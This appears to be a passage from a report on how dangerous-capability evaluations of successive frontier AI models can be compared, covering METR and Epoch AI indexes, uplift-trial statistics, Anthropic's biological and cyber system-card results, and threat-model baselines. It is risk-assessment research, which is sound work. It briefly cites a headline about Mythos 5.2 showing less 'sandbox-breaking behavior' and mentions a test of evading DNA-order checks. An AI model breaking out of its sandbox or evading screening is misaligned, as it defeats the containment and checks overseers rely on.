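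Human working times are also a weak basis for a common scale. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the new set have a measured human time, and METR's staff or other experts estimated the times for the other 26.

Another critique, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that the confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish models that obviously differ. The intervals are wide, at 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 in January and 117 to 480 for GPT-5. But when two models have attempted the same tasks, they can be easier to tell apart than overlapping intervals suggest, because comparing them task by task cancels much of the luck in the choice of tasks. That luck remains when the models have attempted different sets of tasks, so the criticism applies fully to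 comparisons across the revision.

The new set has also aged quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls it nearly saturated. In May, METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Epoch's index of overlapping benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI links dozens of tests at once, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method relies on models that have taken more than one test, where the earlier example relied on shared questions. Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show how A and B compare, so their other scores can show how hard tests 1 and 3 are relative to each other, even though no model has taken both.

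Ho and colleagues applied this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch's current index uses the same basic formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The computer estimates all three for every model and benchmark together by finding values that fit the known scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise 20 percentage points on the first, from 39% to 59%, and 47 points on the second, from 25% to 72%. A gain in raw points therefore means little without the slope of the test.

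As with the Rasch model, someone has to choose where the scale starts, and when the slope varies, they also have to choose the size of a unit. Epoch AI makes both choices by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval around any other model describes its position relative to them. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes do little to distinguish models.

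The index can treat a revised test as a separate benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* does this for the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, so each version has its own difficulty and slope. Scores from models tested on both versions, or on other tests that connect them, link the two. A new test is harder to place on the scale because, as Ho and colleagues point out, the method tends to overestimate difficulty when nearly every model scores close to zero. Assessors introduce harder tests of dangerous capabilities under these same conditions.

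A few shared scores may not be enough to put two sets of benchmarks on one scale. The online notes *Epoch AI* describe a version of the index that Anthropic built for its own use from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few scores link these benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Even within the public index, a model's value can change when the model has not, because Epoch AI recalculates all the values together as new results arrive. A team comparing two models should therefore take both values from the same edition.

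### What a general index leaves out in biology and cybersecurity

A single number can summarise many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A large rise in the general index is therefore a good reason to look for a rise in dangerous capabilities, but it does not show that one has occurred.

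The exceptions matter most in a domain risk assessment. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software test than its general capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. A model trained heavily on biological data could be dangerous even with an ordinary index score. Epoch AI says that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* models four skills instead of one, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

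The general index includes almost no direct evidence about cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index that adds 34 benchmarks. It also describes versions for mathematics and software engineering, but none for biology. These indexes can show that one model has jumped ahead in a field. But because Epoch scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, they can't show whether cyber ability has grown faster than general ability over the years.

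Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows how much judgement goes into such an index. OpenAI used one set-up for its capture-the-flag tests up to its o3 model and a rebuilt one from GPT-5 onwards. Epoch treats the results as two separate sets, which can be linked only through other tests. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws, the creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch counts 65% as a perfect score. Without this adjustment, a model that had solved everything solvable would seem to have plenty of room to improve.

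With these choices, Epoch placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The estimate mostly reflects skill at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and it was much less sure how far the model had advanced at that skill.

An index of this kind also does not measure uplift. Its scale reflects how hard tasks are for AI models relative to one another, while OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns the help a model gives novices. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the index what score would mean that a model could enable a beginner to grow a virus.

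### Keeping old models in working order

Linking two tests by rerunning old models works only if those models can still be run. Of the 19 models that METR did not measure again, some were no longer publicly available, and others were too far from the frontier to affect the trend. The oldest, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR had to keep their old values to draw a trend back to 2019. It ran two other models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old software just before OpenAI withdrew them.

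An assessor who wants to repeat an old measurement needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or a service that still runs exactly those weights. If the original assessors tested a version that rarely refuses, the new ones need that version too. They also need the old prompts, tools and computing budget. Assessors should ideally run the old model twice. The first run uses the old test and tools, and should reproduce the published result to within chance variation. If a model that once scored 60% now scores 50% on several hundred tasks, part of the original setup is missing, and the assessors should find it before going further. The second run uses the new test and tools, and provides the comparison.

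In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This guards against deletion, but storage alone does not give outside assessors access, and the commitment may not cover the refusal-free variant they tested. Anyone can download open-weight models, which avoids the access problem. Meta's three reference models are open-weight, so an institute could keep copies and run them on every new test for decades. But they may trail the best closed models and score zero on the tests that matter most.

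In the last weeks before a developer retires a model, assessors could also run it on a reserve of unpublished tasks and store every answer. When they later use some of those tasks in a new test, they will already have the old model's results. Keeping the comparison is worth this modest amount of work. METR, for example, makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and usually needs one to two weeks for a model.

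### Repeating an uplift trial

An uplift trial is much harder to repeat than a question set. A model can attempt the same question a thousand times without learning from it, as long as each attempt starts afresh, but people who have already tried to grow a virus or break into a network are no longer novices. A second trial therefore needs new participants, who may be more skilled or more motivated than the first group. The supervisors, the laboratory and the AI tools available to the comparison group may also have changed. Anchor items can't remove these differences, because the differences affect the participants as well as the tasks.

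The clean solution is to test both models in the same trial. Assessors recruit one group of people and randomly assign them to three parallel arms, which use the old model, the new model or no model and are otherwise identical. This design is also more precise than subtracting the results of two trials. Suppose the success rate is 20% without a model, 50% with the old one and 60% with the new one. Two separate trials, each with two arms of 36 people, would need 144 participants, and the 95% interval for the difference in uplift would extend about 29 percentage points either way. One trial with three arms of 48 would need the same number of participants, and the interval would extend about 20 points either way.

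Even 20 points is too wide to detect a gain of 10. The number of participants needed in each arm, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting the difference between no model (20%) and the old model (50%) takes about 36 people per arm. Detecting the difference between the old model and the new one (50% and 60%) takes about 385 per arm, because the difference is a third as large and the required number rises with the inverse square of the difference. The laboratory trial described earlier had 153 participants. If assessors split that many people among three arms, they could reliably detect a difference between the two models only of about 26 percentage points or more.

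A trial with three arms of 385 people needs 1,155 participants. If pay, supervision and grading came to $2,000 a person for a short written exercise, the trial would cost about $2.3 million. At $10,000 a person for several weeks of laboratory work, it would cost about $11.6 million. Both rates are assumptions, but whatever the rate, the trial would cost about sixteen times as much as one that only compared the old model with no model, which would need 72 people. A developer that releases several models a year could not pay for the larger trial each time, and the results of a long laboratory trial might arrive after the next model is released.

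Assessors can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring progress in finer steps. A count of completed laboratory stages contains more information than a single pass or fail, although partial progress may matter little to an attacker who needs the whole procedure to work. Assessors could also have each participant use both models, on different tasks and in random order, so that differences in skill between people cancel out. However, what participants learn from the first model may help them with the second, and the tasks must be equally hard. More cheaply, assessors can run the full trial rarely and compare the models in between on question sets and practical tasks. This works only if higher scores on those tests still mean that more novices would succeed in the full trial, which assessors can check only when they run the next one.

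## How far can published assessments of successive models be compared?

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new Claude model, so an outsider can try to follow its biological tests from Claude Opus 4 in 2025 to Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The neighbouring models Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are a good place to start, because Anthropic gave them many of the same tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 followed in February.

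Anthropic judged both models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon. It reaches the upper one if it substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic applied the lower threshold's safeguards to both models and concluded that neither had reached the upper threshold.

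### Tests kept, changed and dropped

The table shows each biological test across three models. The Opus 4 entries come from an online summary of that model's card, *System card*, which lists the tests but not their scores.

| Test | Outside partner named | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Listed | 0.845 and 0.912 | 0.79 and 0.90 |
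| Virology questions with images | SecureBio | Listed | 0.477 | 0.483 |
| Creative-biology questions | SecureBio | Listed | 0.524 | 0.603 |
| Short computational tasks | Faculty | Listed | Passed the lower mark on 3 of 6 | Passed it on 6 of 6 |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | SecureBio | Listed | Threshold not reached | Threshold redefined, no reliable success |
| LAB-Bench laboratory questions | FutureHouse | Listed | Above human level on 3 of 4 sets | Dropped from the risk tests |
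| Weapons-knowledge questions | None | Listed | Named, but no result | Dropped |
| Bioinformatics workflows | None | Not listed | 0.737 | Not listed |
| BioMysteryBench (computational biology) | None | Not listed | Not listed | Above human experts |
| Weapons-acquisition trial | None | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Virology protocol trial | Deloitte | Result published later | Four days allowed | Three days allowed, threshold changed |
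| Creative-biology trial | None | Not listed | Not listed | Added, with 20 participants |
| Expert red teaming | None | Listed | One expert | More than a dozen experts |
| Government red teaming | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not listed | No findings published | No findings published |

Eight of these tests appear in the cards of both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic changed the threshold of the DNA-order test, the threshold and time limit of the protocol trial, and the number of experts in the red teaming. It published no findings from the government exercise. That leaves the first four tests in the table, which Anthropic describes in nearly the same words both times.

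Even on those four, Anthropic seems to have reused the older model's scores instead of running it again. Both cards give Opus 4.5 a score of 0.4771 on the virology questions and 0.524 on the creative-biology questions, and its scores on the two long tasks are also identical. Models answer slightly differently on each run, so new runs would very probably have changed at least one of these scores. Anthropic also refines its prompts by studying where a model fails, so the prompts for Opus 4.6 may have been better than those for Opus 4.5.

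Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the creative-biology questions and the computational tasks, about equally well on the virology questions and the second long task, and worse on the first long task. Scores on the first long task fell from 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.845 for Opus 4.5 and 0.79 for Opus 4.6. Most plausibly, Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at working with software and databases but knew about as much virology. Anthropic also attributes the improvement mainly to better use of tools over many steps.

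The rise from three computational tasks passed to six may overstate the improvement between models. Anthropic grades these tasks on a continuous scale and counts the scores that pass a threshold, so three small gains near the threshold would raise the count as much as three large ones. The actual scores would show the size of the change better.

Written summaries can also contradict the scores. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic describes the model's 0.845 on the first long task as exceeding Sonnet 4.5's 0.89, so someone who read only the summary would have recorded an improvement where the score had fallen. The Opus 4.6 card orders the two scores correctly.

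Anthropic's way of choosing which score to report can also make successive models harder to compare. For each automated biological test, it runs several snapshots of the model from different points in training and reports the highest score. This is a sensible precaution when the aim is to find the limit of what a model can do. But the highest of several scores tends to overstate the model's ability, and the overstatement tends to grow with the number of snapshots. Suppose all the snapshots are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The best of three will then average about 2.5 points above the true level, and the best of eight about 4.3 points above it. A developer that tested three snapshots of the older model and eight of the newer one would, on average, report a gain of nearly two points even if the model had not improved.

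The mix of tests has changed too. Each card's results section describes ten biological tests, of which three were question sets for Opus 4.5 and two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic dropped the tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated, and it reports that its automated tests for the upper threshold can largely no longer rule out dangerous capability, so for Opus 4.6 it relied mainly on uplift trials and expert red teaming. As models get closer to a threshold, the decision depends more on the kinds of evidence that are hardest to compare between releases.

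The red-teaming findings for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are hard to compare because the number of people questioning the model changed. For Opus 4.5, one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model over two days and found that, unlike its predecessors, it produced some creative ideas that were credible as threats. For Opus 4.6, a panel of twelve found the model to be a fast and useful research assistant that did not consistently produce new ideas. Claude may have become less creative in three months, but twelve people may also be harder to impress than one, or the first specialist may have been unusually generous. Anthropic could have separated these explanations by having the panel question both models without knowing which was which.

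### The virology protocol trials

In the virology protocol trial, people with PhD-level expertise write out the steps for reconstructing a challenging virus but do no laboratory work. One group uses a version of Claude without the usual refusals, and the comparison group has only the internet. Deloitte Consulting designed the trial and the scoring guide. Graders give each protocol an overall score and count its critical failures, up to a maximum of 18. By design, a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

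The figures below all come from the protocol trial. They exclude the weapons-acquisition trial in the Opus 4 card because it is a different study.

| | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days allowed | Not stated | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average score with the model | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668, later given as 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Score relative to the comparison group | 1.32 times | 1.82 times | 1.97 times | Not stated |
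| Average critical failures | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | 6.6 |

Anthropic's own figures of 1.82 and 1.97 each compare a group that used the model with the comparison group from the same trial. Dividing the scores by these figures gives the comparison groups' approximate scores: 0.31 in the Sonnet 3.7 trial, 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic was right not to use one comparison group for all the trials. Dividing Opus 4's score by the comparison score from the Opus 4.5 trial would have given an uplift of 1.47 times instead of 1.82.

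Readers' impression of how much changed between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 also depends on whether an account gives the ratio or the difference, though both measures are valid. The ratio rose by only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, while the gap between people with and without the model rose by almost half, from 0.22 to 0.33.

The restated result for Opus 4.5 matters more. Three months after reporting a score of 0.668, Anthropic gave it as 0.61 and did not explain the change. If the comparison group's score stayed at 0.34, the uplift falls to about 1.80 times, slightly below that of Opus 4, and the apparent progress between the two models disappears. Anthropic may also have revised the comparison group's score, which could make the ratio higher or lower. The restated number of critical failures was slightly better, at 5.6 instead of 5.8.

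Anthropic explains much smaller corrections elsewhere. The changelog of the Opus 4.6 card records that the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a general knowledge test, fell from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better check found three more cases of cheating. A similar note about the virology trial would have shown whether Anthropic corrected an error, regraded the protocols or left out some participants.

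Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had registered that it would treat an uplift of more than two times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important signal. The comparison score was 0.34, so the original average of 0.668 was only about 0.01 below the 0.68 that marks a twofold uplift. In the next card, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8, which is stricter, and did not mention the uplift threshold. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose 6.6 failures were above both failure thresholds.

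The scores rise from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5 and then fall with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic points out that the time limits differed. Among the three Opus models, scores rise with the time allowed, from 0.50 in two days to 0.52 in three and 0.61 in four. The critical failures follow the same order. The different time limits could therefore have produced this pattern even if the three models had been equally helpful.

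The comparison groups give a rough estimate of how much the extra time raised scores. People without a model scored about 0.07 higher with four days than with two. People with a model scored 0.17 higher by the original figure, or 0.11 by the restated one. Time therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, unless people with a model make better use of extra days. By the same estimate, having one day less would lower scores by about 0.03, but scores fell by 0.09 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

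Chance could account for the rest. Anthropic does not state in the text how many people took part, so any estimate has to assume a group size. If each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups would be about ±0.13, and a fall of 0.09 would be well within it. The interval for a difference in uplift, which involves four groups, would be about ±0.19. The measured uplift grew by only 0.10 between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which would also be within the interval.

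The trials therefore don't show that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5, or that Opus 4.5 was more helpful than Opus 4. The rise from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5 is more likely to be real, because it is larger and appears in the scores, the ratios and the critical failures. It is still uncertain, because the first trial's time limit is unstated.

An average can also hide the participants who matter most. An average of 5.6 critical failures would be much less reassuring if most people had made seven and a few had made none than if everyone had made five or six, because an attacker needs only one protocol that works. It would be useful to report the lowest number of failures in each group as well as the average.

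### The creative-biology trial

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also reported a trial with 20 molecular biologists with doctorates. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows, using either the model and web search or the internet alone. The graders, who included specialists in the field and former government staff, scored the people with the model about twice as high as the others, but did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

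This factor of two is close to the 1.97 from the virology trial, but the two figures come from different tasks with different scoring, so they can't show whether Opus 4.6 gave more help than Opus 4.5. The creative-biology trial compared the models directly, and Anthropic found no significant difference between participants who used Opus 4.6 and those who used Opus 4.5.

If a trial with small groups finds no significant difference between a model and its predecessor, that is weak evidence that the two are equally helpful, because the trial could miss a considerable improvement. With ten people using each model, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 1.3 standard deviations. At that size, the average person with the better model outperforms about 90% of the people with the other one.

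### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic changed how it judges risk in 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model was the first assessed under a new version of the company's policy. Anthropic now puts less emphasis on whether a model passes or fails a threshold, according to the summary, and more on an overall assessment of risk, which it publishes in regular reports covering all its models.

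The reference model also changes from card to card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares it with the most capable Claude model of the time and concludes that it does not advance the frontier. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reaches a similar conclusion by comparing it with Claude Fable 5. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a model needs a full new assessment, but an outsider who wants to know how Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in biology learns only that neither was better overall than the model it was compared with.

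In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compared that model with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found only modest differences across its chemical and biological tests, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help people make known weapons but had not reached the next threshold, which concerns new ones. Three weeks earlier, it had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, in that model's *System Card* (2026).

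When each new model is found to differ only modestly from the last, the gains can add up unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges this risk of ratcheting in both Opus cards. It does not treat the creative-biology questions as strong evidence that a model is below the upper threshold, because gradual gains on them could hide that a model has crossed an important line. The scores can still show how far the gains have accumulated, which repeated descriptions of a difference as "modest" cannot. Scores on these questions rose from 0.488 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.603 for Opus 4.6, a total of 11.5 points over two steps, the first of which was less than four points.

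In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, experts each spent 16 hours using the model on one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished in the time without the model.

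The rise of almost 80%, from 8.4 days to 15, depends on what the participants chose to write, because a more ambitious report takes longer to reproduce even if the model contributed no more to it. Both results are also opinions about what would have happened without the model, which a comparison group, like the one in the virology trials, would measure directly. The change of method ends the series of comparable results, because nobody can convert the 15 working days into a ratio to compare with the 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

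Feasibility scores from the same exercise hardly changed, and no report for any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10. Mythos 5.2 may therefore save experts much more time without making their plans more workable. Anthropic found that the model was still poor at judging how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, but objects that the company does not state what result would have changed its mind. Without such a figure, an outsider can see that the numbers went up but not how much room is left. The objection has less force against a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, since no single number could settle it. Anthropic could still have described a combination of results that would have been enough.

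### Cyber tests close to their ceiling

Anthropic's cyber tests changed less between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Both cards report results under the same six headings: websites, cryptography, breaking into programs, reverse engineering, networks, and Cybench, the set of challenges that Meta also used. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic added an assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Later results come from a larger test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. The 95% interval for the 8.3-point gain is about 6 to 11 points even if the two results are treated as independent, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

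The gain looks larger when measured by flaws missed than by flaws found. The number found rose by about 10%, while the number missed fell from 342 to 190, or by 44%. The drop in misses will become more informative as scores approach 100%. All these flaws were already public, so the newer model may also have read about more of them in training. A fairer comparison would use only flaws that became public after both models' training data ended.

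Two other claims about Mythos 5.2 compare it with different models. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reports that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in finding flaws in Firefox. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos 5.2 found. The Mozilla comparison may understate the improvement, because Mozilla had already fixed many of the easier flaws before Mythos 5.2 began. It may also overstate the improvement if the second search was longer or covered more code.

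The links between the cards give an approximate ranking of the models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the Opus 5.5 card, and that Mythos 5.2 did better than Opus 5.5 on CVE Rediscovery. Mythos 5.2 is therefore probably better than Mythos 5.1 at finding known flaws, and the Mozilla result supports this. CVE Rediscovery does not test planning or carrying out a whole attack, so the ranking does not cover those abilities.

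### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

The two companies have one biological test that could link their results. SecureBio's virology questions are available to the major developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and experts average 22.1% on them. Anthropic uses the hardest version, where a model must select all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A score from an easier version of the same questions would not be comparable.

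OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic against those available in 2023, so the same model would tend to look more dangerous by OpenAI's measure. Anthropic's trials also do not quite match its own baseline, because their comparison groups had access to the internet of 2025 or 2026.

OpenAI rebuilt its capture-the-flag tests between o3 and GPT-5, which limits what anyone can conclude about cyber risk from its older scores. Equal scores could also lead to different decisions at different companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' policies and finds that OpenAI links stronger safeguards to what a model can do in a cyber attack, whereas Anthropic no longer has a cyber threshold.

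### What an outsider can work out

Outsiders could try to avoid these problems by testing the public models themselves, but this is hard with the newest ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but it blocks most biological research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, answers the blocked requests instead. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos 5.2.

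An outsider's score for Fable is therefore partly a score for Opus 5. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biological requests than Fable 5.1. Suppose both versions of Fable could solve 70% of a set of tasks, and Opus 5, which answers the blocked ones, could solve 55%. If the share of blocked tasks fell from 50% to 30%, the measured score would rise from 62.5% to 65.5% although Fable itself had not improved. Anthropic can avoid this problem because it has versions without safeguards.

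That advantage makes outsiders dependent on what Anthropic reports about its methods. Under McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard, developers should describe the people in a comparison group, the conditions they worked under and how the graders reached their scores. For the virology protocol trial, Anthropic states the participants' level of training, what the comparison group could use and most of the time limits. The text does not give the number of participants, which outsiders would need to calculate how much chance might have affected the result. It also does not identify the graders, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same people graded each trial.

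The list of contributors to a test may also be incomplete. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it added a note that another organisation, CAIS, had contributed to the virology test. An outsider comparing the partners named in two cards could therefore mistake an omission for a change of partner.

Published results show that Anthropic's models improved on the creative-biology questions and that recent ones find more known software flaws. They also show which results Anthropic relied on when its automated tests stopped being informative. They are not good enough to estimate how much more Opus 4.6 helped an expert than Opus 4.5 did, or to place Mythos 5.2 on the same scale as either. Anterola and colleagues met a similar limit when they tried to derive a common numerical threshold for all companies. They managed an approximate one for cyber risk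 but found the evidence on biological risk too thin.

Developers have a good reason to leave some details out of published assessments. A full scoring guide for the virology trial would show readers which errors to avoid, and examples of the best answers might be more dangerous. In nuclear security, the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude models and gives Anthropic only general results and guidance, which Anthropic does not publish. Even Anthropic therefore cannot compare its own models in detail in that field.

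However, security does not explain most of the gaps in the biological series. It would not help anyone grow a virus to know the number of participants, the range of scores, the time limit in the Sonnet 3.7 trial, why 0.668 was changed to 0.61, or whether Anthropic ran the older model again. Where the task has to stay secret, an outside reviewer with access could confirm that two trials used the same task, scoring guide and grading standard, and the developer could publish only that confirmation.

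## Can the threat model and the threshold stay fixed?

A developer can repeat every test exactly and still reach a different verdict. A score shows only how well a model did on some tasks. The verdict also depends on the threat model and the wording of the threshold, and developers revise both from time to time.

### One score, two attackers

Anterola and colleagues write the yearly harm from one kind of attack as

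expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that each attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. The harm a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. A test score helps assessors estimate the harm with the model, but their estimate of the harm without it depends on what they assume about the attacker.

Suppose an attacker can break into a network either by phishing (tricking an employee into giving access) or by exploiting a flaw in the software. If the two methods succeed independently, the chance of getting in is

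1 − (1 − p_phishing) × (1 − p_flaw)

A new model might raise the chance of exploiting a flaw from 10% to 40%. An attacker who cannot phish at all gains 30 percentage points. An attacker whose phishing already works 60% of the time has an overall chance of success that rises from 64% to 76%, a gain of 12 points. If the developer's threshold were a gain of 20 points, the same model with the same score would cross it under the first threat model but not the second.

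The route also matters. When an attack has several stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a beginner's chances at three stages are 80%, 10% and 50%, the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. A model that raises the 10% to 40% makes success four times as likely, at 16%. For an expert with the same chances at the other two stages, a model that raises the middle one from 80% to 85% raises the overall chance only from 32% to 34%. A high score on tasks from that middle stage would therefore be alarming if assessors were considering beginners, but would hardly matter if they were considering experts.

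Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave such assumptions unstated. Zhang proposes that they describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register how they will analyse a trial before they see the data. Time is easy to overlook, but when Anthropic changed the time limit in its virology trials, it also changed how patient an attacker the trials represented.

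### What the attacker has without the model

The counterfactual baseline is also part of the threat model, and developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI dates its biological baseline to 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares the model with a world that has no generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a dated baseline for its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons (CB-2), but not for its threshold on known ones (CB-1).

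| Threshold | What the attacker has without the model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High for biology and chemistry | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, High for cyber | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, first uplift level for cyber and for biological and similar weapons | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The best AI models of 2023 |

These baselines also differ in which tools they include. Google DeepMind's excludes generative AI but gives no year, so it could include a conventional hacking tool from 2025. OpenAI's biological baseline would exclude a laboratory kit from 2025. Anthropic's baseline includes GPT-4, released in 2023, so help that GPT-4 could already give does not count towards CB-2.

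All three dated or AI-free baselines stay roughly the same as models improve. A moving baseline includes whatever AI tools attackers can already get. Suppose beginners succeed at a task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 38% with a rival company's free model and 40% with the new model. The uplift is 30 percentage points against the fixed baseline and 2 against the moving one. A government deciding whether to prepare for more attacks needs the 30-point figure, because it includes everything that AI has added. A developer asking what would change if it withheld the new model needs the 2-point figure.

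OpenAI had to weigh both before it released gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that Meta later used as a reference. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Zhang recounts, it scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model and about as well as open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. gpt-oss-120b added little on this test compared with the other open-weight models, but it may have added a great deal compared with what a beginner could find in 2021.

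A fixed baseline gets harder to test against every year. Assessors in 2026 can't recruit people who have the habits and search engines of 2021. They could give the comparison group an archive of old pages and an old search tool, but this would only approximate the original conditions. In cybersecurity, the amount of harm without AI is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $10 billion would be a 10% rise at the low end of that interval and a 1% rise at the high end.

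A threshold with a fixed baseline can also saturate, as a test can. Once one model has crossed it, more capable successors will normally cross it too, so developers can no longer use it to distinguish between them. They then need a higher threshold or a comparison with a recent model.

A worse flaw of moving baselines is that developers move them by releasing models. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can correctly argue that its own model adds little because the other is available, yet attackers are much better equipped than they were a week earlier. If every developer reasoned this way, risk could rise indefinitely without any release being responsible for it.

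OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use a fixed baseline to judge capability and a moving one to decide which safeguards a model needs. When Google DeepMind reviews a dangerous model before release, it can take into account any other public models that are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must first find that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

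This division makes sense because the two decisions concern different things, but it means that outsiders cannot infer a model's capability from its safeguards. A 2027 model could have lighter safeguards than an equally capable 2026 model only because a competitor had released a similar model in between.

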